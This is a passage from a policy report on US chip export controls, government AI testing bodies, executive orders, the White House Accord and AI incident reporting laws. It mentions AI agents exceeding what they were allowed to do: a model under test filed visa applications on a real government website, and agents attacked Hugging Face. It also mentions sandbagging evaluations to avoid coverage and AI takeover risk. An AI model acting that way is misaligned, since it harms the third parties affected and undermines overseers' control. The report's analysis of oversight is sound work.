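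Some of this investment came to the region only because earlier American rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying the same chips at home, so part of the loss is a windfall that those rules created. But the countries can still resent losing it, and the United States needs their help. Singaporean authorities took part in the inspection of Megaspeed, and American agents can't police warehouses in Johor by themselves. BIS has chosen to pressure these countries. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and a lower export-control status among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Pressure may produce more inspections in the short run, but it gives these governments little reason to volunteer information.

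### How has China retaliated?

Critics also argue that the controls increase distrust and encourage a race. Supporters reply that China wanted its own chips and its own advanced AI long before 2022. That is true, but it doesn't explain China's restrictions on minerals, some of which China imposed in direct response to American restrictions.

In December 2024, soon after the Biden administration tightened its export rules on chipmaking tools and memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. Manufacturers need these materials to make semiconductors and weapons. China accounts for 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of natural graphite and 36% of mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025 cited in the Hindustan Times article *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

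China imposed controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, but it did so during a tariff dispute, so the chip rules can't fairly be blamed. It broadened the controls in October, the month after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, China suspended several of its measures for a year and the United States suspended the subsidiary rule. China had used its minerals to get relief from an American export control, and it has good reason to try again.

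China's answer to the remote-access rule of November 2026 has been much milder. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. In an otherwise standard protest, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. A week later, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January 2027. It could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire.

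This restraint is hard to interpret. Chinese officials may have concluded that Trump would soften the rule, especially after he helped bring Huang back to Nvidia. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that Beijing was "having some patience" with a government whose agencies had different practices. Xi also wants calm abroad as he prepares for a party congress. Or Beijing may doubt that BIS will enforce the rule, in which case its real response will come if BIS starts refusing licences.

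China has also kept some of its restrictions throughout. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and may not supply the US military. The trade truce and China's pause on its additional rare earth controls both expire on 10 January 2027.

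### Have the controls made agreement harder?

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what the US administration calls super intelligence. The next exchange was due by November (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 10 November, Bessent said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents.

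The Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule six days later, just before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The meeting still went ahead, which suggests that chip controls don't make all cooperation impossible. According to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

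The talks produced little, however. VOA notes that no written statement from them included the military understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is much vaguer than what Bessent described. Neither version includes a way for one country to check what the other's armed forces are doing, or limits the models that anyone may train.

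China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, the subject on which the two governments disagree most, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Leaving them out may have kept the two governments talking, but a serious agreement on advanced AI would have to cover the chips used to train it.

Shenzhen therefore shows that talks can survive a new control, but not what they might have achieved without one. China's Commerce Ministry says the rule departs from a consensus between the two leaders, and if Chinese officials believe that, they will put less trust in the next American promise. Beijing might also find that a deal with Trump does not bind Congress. Democrats won both houses on 3 November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for stricter chip controls from January.

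### One control, opposite strategies

People who support chip controls may want to win a race with China or to end one. A set of four plans that the AI Futures Project uses in its own discussions makes the difference clearer. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the project from 2025, describes them:

| Plan | Who is in charge | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
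| A | Governments, under an international agreement | The United States and China slow down together and check each other |
| B | The US government, without a strong agreement | The United States builds a lead of at least a year, then spends it on safety research |
| C | Companies, with the leader fairly worried about safety | The leading company gathers compute, then uses its own lead for safety |
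| D | Companies, with the leader unworried | The companies race, and only a few employees work on the risks |

Nick Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the safest. He estimates that the risk of a takeover, whether by AI or by people using it, would be at most half as high as under Plan B. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement. The difference in risk matters for chip export controls because a measure that makes Plan B work better can make Plan A less likely.

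Chip controls serve Plan B by holding China back while the United States builds its lead. But the lead is still too short. Extending it to a year would require cutting China's training compute by about 70%, according to rough figures from the Institute for Progress. Stopping distillation from American models might help Plan B as much as that cut, since the institute says distillation has halved the lead.

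Plan A requires each side to be confident that the other has no hidden chips and isn't using declared chips for forbidden training. Marsh proposes a chip registry, a database of where advanced AI chips are and who owns them. He also wants the United States to develop equipment that would restrict a data centre to running approved models, so that it couldn't train new ones. Governments could then leave the data centre on, which would give its owner less reason to fight the agreement. Fitting and inspecting the equipment would take a few thousand vetted people.

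Controls on chip sales make such a registry harder to build because they encourage smuggling. By Epoch's central estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 could in principle equip 66 clusters of ten thousand H100s each. An American negotiator would have to find most of these chips before trusting a Chinese promise. The controls also increase demand for Chinese-made chips, which create the same difficulty.

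The controls also change what each government can expect without a deal, which can either help or prevent an agreement. Suppose an agreement is worth 60 points to each side, while racing is worth 50 to the United States and 65 to China. China refuses to sign. If chip controls raise the value of racing by 8 points for the United States and lower it by 8 for China, racing is worth 58 and 57, and both prefer the agreement. But if racing is worth 55 to each side without the controls, both would sign. Adding the controls makes racing worth 63 to the United States and 47 to China, so the United States refuses.

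Which case applies depends on which government is more reluctant to reach an agreement, and in late 2026 that seems to be the United States. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that his country opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI, while Xi called for joint work on its risks. Xi risked little by saying so, and he doesn't appear to have offered inspectors access to Chinese data centres. Still, if the American government is the more reluctant one, making the race more attractive to it is a poor way to get an agreement.

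Marsh is unsure whether the controls do more good than harm, and reports that opinions within the AI Futures Project differ. He prefers controls on chipmaking tools, which slow China's own production, combined with looser rules for chips whose location or use can be verified. The United States could then trade access for verification, and China would get more computing power that both sides could count. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 only because they suspected that the chip could be tracked, which suggests that such a bargain would be hard to reach.

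## What can government AI testing bodies do?

Governments can estimate a developer's computing power by counting its chips, but to learn what its models can do, officials have to test them or rely on what the developer tells them. The American and British testing bodies can examine a model before release only if the developer lets them, and neither can stop the release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand information and have a model withdrawn from the market, but it does not approve models before release.

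### What does a government test add to a developer's own?

Developers test their own models and know them better than any outsider does, but they also profit from releasing them and choose which results to publish. A government body has no models to sell, and it can give every company's models the same tests. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it can compare each new model with earlier ones.

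Governments also hold secret information relevant to the tests, such as how hostile states attack networks. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, six US companies promised to hire outside evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* what government testers would still do if companies hire their own evaluators. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The companies can also limit what their evaluators see, or stop using them.

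However, government testers face the same technical problems as everyone else. There is no standard way to test AI agents, which take many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent asked to book a flight had booked the right one. An agent could pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way.

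### One evaluation, from access to decision

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) early access to it, although no British law required it to do so. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of test that AISI then ran.

In the first kind, called capture-the-flag, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

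Each of these tasks tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts by exploring the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Even a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would complete all 32 only about 3% of the time if it could not retry.

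Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of that network, so the failure is only weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

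AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. A well-funded attacker could afford more, so the results may understate what the model can do. They may also overstate it, because the networks had no defenders and fewer security tools than many real ones, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

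AISI made no recommendation about release. Anthropic had already decided against a general release, and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI advised potential victims to install security updates, control who has access to systems and keep good logs. It also decided to build harder tests that include active defenders. The evaluation gave the public an independent check on Anthropic's claims, but Anthropic still made the decision about the model.

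A month later AISI tested a newer version, which took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck, because a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

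The retest also shows how quickly a result can go out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, although AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

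### How do the three bodies compare?

The American body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own; part of the Commerce Department | No statute of its own; part of the science and technology ministry | Commission decision of 2024 and the AI Act |
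| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 in 2025, including staff who fund research and promote AI |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with the developer | By agreement with the developer | No routine access |
| Power to compel information | None | None | Yes, backed by fines |
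| Power to block release | None | None | No advance approval, but can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Duty to publish | None | None | A list of models with systemic risk, but not its evaluations |

The British budget is an inference from the Associated Press report of 8 November 2026, which puts CAISSI's at about one-eighth of it.

A testing body without legal powers relies on developers' goodwill. Developers have some reasons to cooperate, since they get free expert testing and a chance to show that they are responsible. But a company that expects a bad result can refuse, so testers may never see the models that most need testing. Open models such as Kimi K3 are an exception, because testers don't need permission once the models are released.

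### How did the AI Safety Institute become CAISSI?

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

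President Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, but he kept the institute. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence in rivals' AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that he also told it to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That is an odd task for a testing body, because a foreign government might want to regulate a model based on its test results.

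The rebrand changed the center's name more than its work. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of security risks among the center's main tasks. Because the center was a civilian body, it could share its findings with the public and other researchers.

In April 2026 the center hired a former Anthropic researcher as its director, and the White House made him leave within days. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months. In May the center announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, and the White House made it take down the announcement. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments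 while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center continued to test models for other parts of the government.

It got its present name in the autumn, probably because of an order that Trump signed on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the order tells the government to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows.

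By November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was also running the center. It had not resumed its public reports, although Congress had been asking about them since August. In October, however, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks AI models pose in chemistry, which it had developed through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But a new test does not replace test results, which would show how dangerous particular models are.

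The center has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 9363, would establish it in law and give it $20 million a year, about a quarter of what the British institute has. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say what the center would need.

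Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA carried a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier.

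Critics fear that the White House will use this arrangement to change or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Defenders reply that a small office deep inside the Commerce Department has little influence, and that moving it closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. A White House official said that poor coordination with Commerce had made the move necessary.

The evidence so far favours the critics. The public lost access to the center's reports in June, and Cairncross, who helped to stop them, is now one of the people its staff would answer to. The promised influence has not yet brought the center a larger budget or a permanent director. But Kratsios told Congress in July that the center could use more resources, so the defenders may still be right. A published report critical of an American company's model would be good evidence that the center has kept its independence.

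OpenAI also wants a stronger center. Its support is useful because the company knows how good the testing is, but OpenAI has its own interests and may well prefer a technical body it has worked with for years to security officials who might delay its releases.

### What does Executive Order 14409 do?

Models such as Mythos, which can carry out cyber attacks, disrupted the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI. On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Among other things, the order told agencies to design a voluntary testing framework within 60 days, by 1 August. The White House says it finished the framework on time. The order's text is the best public guide to what the framework contains.

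The order describes a process in three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other "trusted partners".
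3. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end at the first release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public can use the model. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still take part. The order also rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. If the NSA finds a model dangerous, it can warn the developer and other agencies, but the order gives it no power to stop the release.

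The order also defines covered models by their cyber capabilities alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. CAISI's work also covers biological and chemical risks, but the order does not mention the center. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of the tests, in consultation with the Commerce Department through NIST. Hindustan Times reports that some officials were annoyed because the order seemed to give a new group work that the center was already doing. The center has some role in the framework, according to CNA, but the public does not know what it is.

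CISA may not be ready for the job. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted in June that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

### Has the White House published the framework?

It had not done so by mid-November 2026, as far as public reporting shows. On 3 August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified. The framework was not classified, but the White House would not release it or say who had seen it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also names Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that would learn the details.

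CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued four government offices under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request official records. It sought the framework, a list of the companies taking part, and the legal authority for the arrangement, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (online by 2 November).

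The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and avoid being covered. An adversary could also learn from the thresholds which attacks the government fears most. But these reasons don't explain why the government won't publish an unclassified document about who tests what, when and under which rules. Without one, other countries and smaller developers can't copy or criticise the process, and Congress can't easily tell whether the companies are following it.

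The secrecy is more of a problem because the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the tests. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. An extra check would take time from a short 30-day window, but it could catch errors without making the tests public. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. There are currently no public criteria, although early access to a powerful model could be very valuable to a company.

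Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler want to make the reviews compulsory. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access before they first release a covered model, and again after major changes. Reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber attacks. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and a developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but if the agency had too few testers, models could be released before their reviews were finished.

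### What can the EU AI Office enforce?

The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which holds the legal powers. Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The 90-day run on ten thousand chips described at the start would take about 3 × 10^25 operations, about three times this threshold.

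For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone who broke these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must provide access to the model, including its source code if necessary. If the Commission finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or take it off the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

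These powers work best on models that a developer runs on its own servers and can switch off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. A developer can also avoid the Act by not offering a model in the EU, though it would lose a large market.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers against a company yet. The powers had applied for less than four months by late November, and the Commission has to give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before fining it, so a quick penalty was unlikely. Much of what the office learns comes through a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Companies that follow the code's safety chapter send the office a risk report for each new model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release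 it.

Developers write those reports themselves. To check a report on a model like Mythos Preview, the office would need tests as demanding as the ones AISI has spent three years building, or outside experts who can supply them.

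## Who in government is responsible, and what must companies tell them?

When a testing body finds that a model is dangerous, someone with authority has to act, but no US law gives that job to one person or agency. Since October 2026 a temporary task force under the director of national intelligence has coordinated federal AI policy, but it has no power of its own to make rules for companies. Companies' legal duties to report AI incidents come mainly from US states and the European Union.

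### Which federal instruments bind anyone?

A president can give orders to federal agencies but needs a law from Congress to impose requirements on companies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order required companies that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model to report the training run, their security measures and their safety test results to the Commerce Department. In 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile.

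Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 lasted longer. It told agencies how to use and test AI, and made the AI Safety Institute the industry's main contact in government. The AGORA database of AI policies, in its entry *National Security Memorandum on AI*, classifies the memorandum as applying mainly to the government. The risk framework that the memorandum produced for agencies was still in place in December 2025, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025).

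Trump replaced Biden's policy in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) instructs cabinet secretaries and the heads of the intelligence agencies, not developers. New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026) reports that the memorandum gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the memorandum and Executive Order 14409, signed the same week, as a move away from letting companies act as they choose. But the order left testing voluntary, so developers gained no new duties.

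| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Agencies, and developers of the largest models | Revoked January 2025 |
| National security memorandum (2024) | Agencies | Rescinded June 2026 |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Nobody directly; it recommends actions to agencies | Current policy |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Law |
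| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Agencies; companies may volunteer | In force |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Agencies | In force |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Nobody legally | First deadline 31 December |

### What did the companies promise in the White House Accord?

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined a similar pledge under Biden, did not sign. The accord commits each signatory to four layers of control. On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's task force and agreed dates for the four layers, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

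| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 |
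| An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

These dates are mostly for setting up the system, and none of the announced dates is for a finished audit. A company can hire an auditor on 31 December without letting it examine anything until the spring. Business Standard points out that the Accord also has no common auditor or testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who check different things, and nobody could compare the results.

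Under the White House's four-point AI accord, the auditor's reports go to the company's own board committee. The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), gives neither the government nor the public a right to see them, and a signatory could keep all four promises without telling officials anything.

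A signatory that breaks its promises faces no penalty under the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document does not name a federal agency to supervise compliance or set up any certification. Other laws might still apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that falsely claims to have an independent audit. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that misleads them about its controls.

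Both routes need a claim specific enough to be disproved. A promise of "robust" controls is hard to disprove, so the minimum standards due in January matter more than they may seem to. If the companies publish precise standards, outsiders can hold them to those standards. But the companies are writing the standards themselves and have good reason to keep them vague.

Biden's voluntary commitments of July 2023 offer some evidence of how well companies keep such promises. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their pledges, and only some said yes (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. MIT Technology Review had earlier found progress on security and on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but more left to do on public reporting and on ways for outsiders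 to report problems. The companies did best on measures that also protect their own products, although it is unclear whether the pledge caused any of the progress.

The Accord includes a clause stating that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement "a start". Trump still opposes federal legislation.

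### What is the Super Intelligence Force for?

Trump announced the task force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its vice chairs are Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

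This membership gives the Force influence in most of the agencies that matter. But its leaders all have other demanding jobs, and it lasts only as long as the president wants it to. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. The president can extend the Force's work or hand that work to an agency.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. The charter calls for a review of how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other AI incidents, and for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main manager of the risks. The Force's report is therefore unlikely to propose a licensing agency, although Clayton has left room for mandatory reporting.

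The Force has already changed its position on reporting once. In early October, after Anthropic revealed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website, the Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton said a few days later that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". He also said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website.

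By 12 November, officials at a Force meeting had urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months so that companies would report serious ones, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News. An official said the agencies' older standards for taking regulatory action might discourage companies from sharing important information.

Companies have reason to worry that their incident reports will be used against them. A useful report says what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Agencies can promise to show restraint themselves, but they can't stop private lawsuits or bind a state's attorney general. OpenAI already faces a class action over its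 agents' attack on the software company Hugging Face. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to say as little as possible. Only a law could give reports broader protection, and it would have to do so without excusing the conduct that the reports reveal.

Michael is designing the process through which companies will report incidents, and he was still discussing it with them in mid-November. He also oversees the Pentagon's own AI programme. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office that runs the programme answers to him and wants an "SI-First" military. He will therefore set the reporting rules for companies whose products his department is eager to buy. He has direct reasons to want reliable models, but also reasons to avoid a reporting system that delays them or embarrasses their makers.

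For now, companies have voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October. It introduces the idea of a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits or human oversight set by its operator. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent that misbehaves because an attacker tricked it does not count, because the agencies treat the attacker as having instructed it. The guidance also covers near-misses, and it gives companies channels for reporting both incidents and near-misses to the three agencies.

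### What do the Justice Department and the Pentagon do?

The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which it created by a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists six jobs:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI
- keep its offices from working on the same case at cross purposes
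- recommend enforcement priorities
- act as the main contact for Clayton's group
- take over the work of an earlier AI task force
- write guidance on prosecutions and company compliance, and advise on legislation

The associate attorney general and an associate deputy attorney general chair it on the attorney general's behalf. Unlike Clayton's group, it belongs to a department that can investigate and prosecute. It mainly targets foreign states, criminal organisations, fraudsters and others who misuse AI, so it is unclear how much attention it will give to a developer whose model escapes the developer's controls.

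The task force can ask to hear from prosecutors before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle. The memorandum does not expressly require the task force's approval, but Bracewell expects the extra step to cause delay and give companies' lawyers another office to lobby.

The unit that coordinates federal AI prosecutions absorbed an earlier task force, created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered inconsistent with its policy. The unit is therefore also responsible for suing the states that have placed duties on developers.

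The Pentagon is the only part of the US government with a statutory duty to plan for AGI. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy, requires it to set up a steering committee of senior officials on AGI (Toh, 2025, *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*). The committee must study how AI more advanced than today's might develop, what adversaries might do with it, and how the armed forces should adopt and control it. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, a day before the report from Clayton's group.

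Section 1533 of the same act addresses the AI that the Pentagon buys or builds. It required a team to assess models by June 2026 and to complete a department-wide framework by June 2027, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use. Developers that want Pentagon contracts will have to meet the resulting requirements, so the act could change their behaviour without regulating them. It does not cover models that a company uses only internally or sells only to the public.

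### What must companies report by law?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US state law of its kind to take effect, in January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to resemble California's law. Both laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

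| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of similar models | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What | Critical safety incidents; large developers also send summaries of the risks from using models internally | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents and possible remedies |
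| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; internal-use summaries about every three months | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
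| What can follow | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | The Commission can demand information, impose fines and restrict or withdraw the model |

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general pattern but also requires large developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance, which the California and New York laws do not. This requirement resembles the third promise in the White House Accord, except that companies can't choose to drop it. Signatories to the EU's code of practice normally have to bring in outside evaluators too, but they can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find anyone qualified.

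The state offices that receive reports can do little with them. California's emergency service can coordinate a response and warn other agencies, but SB 53 does not let it order a developer to switch off a model. The attorney general can punish a company that fails to report or breaks its own published plan, but punishment does not itself stop the danger. The fines are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is €15 million, or roughly 3%. The difference is far greater for the largest developers because the EU's limit grows with revenue.

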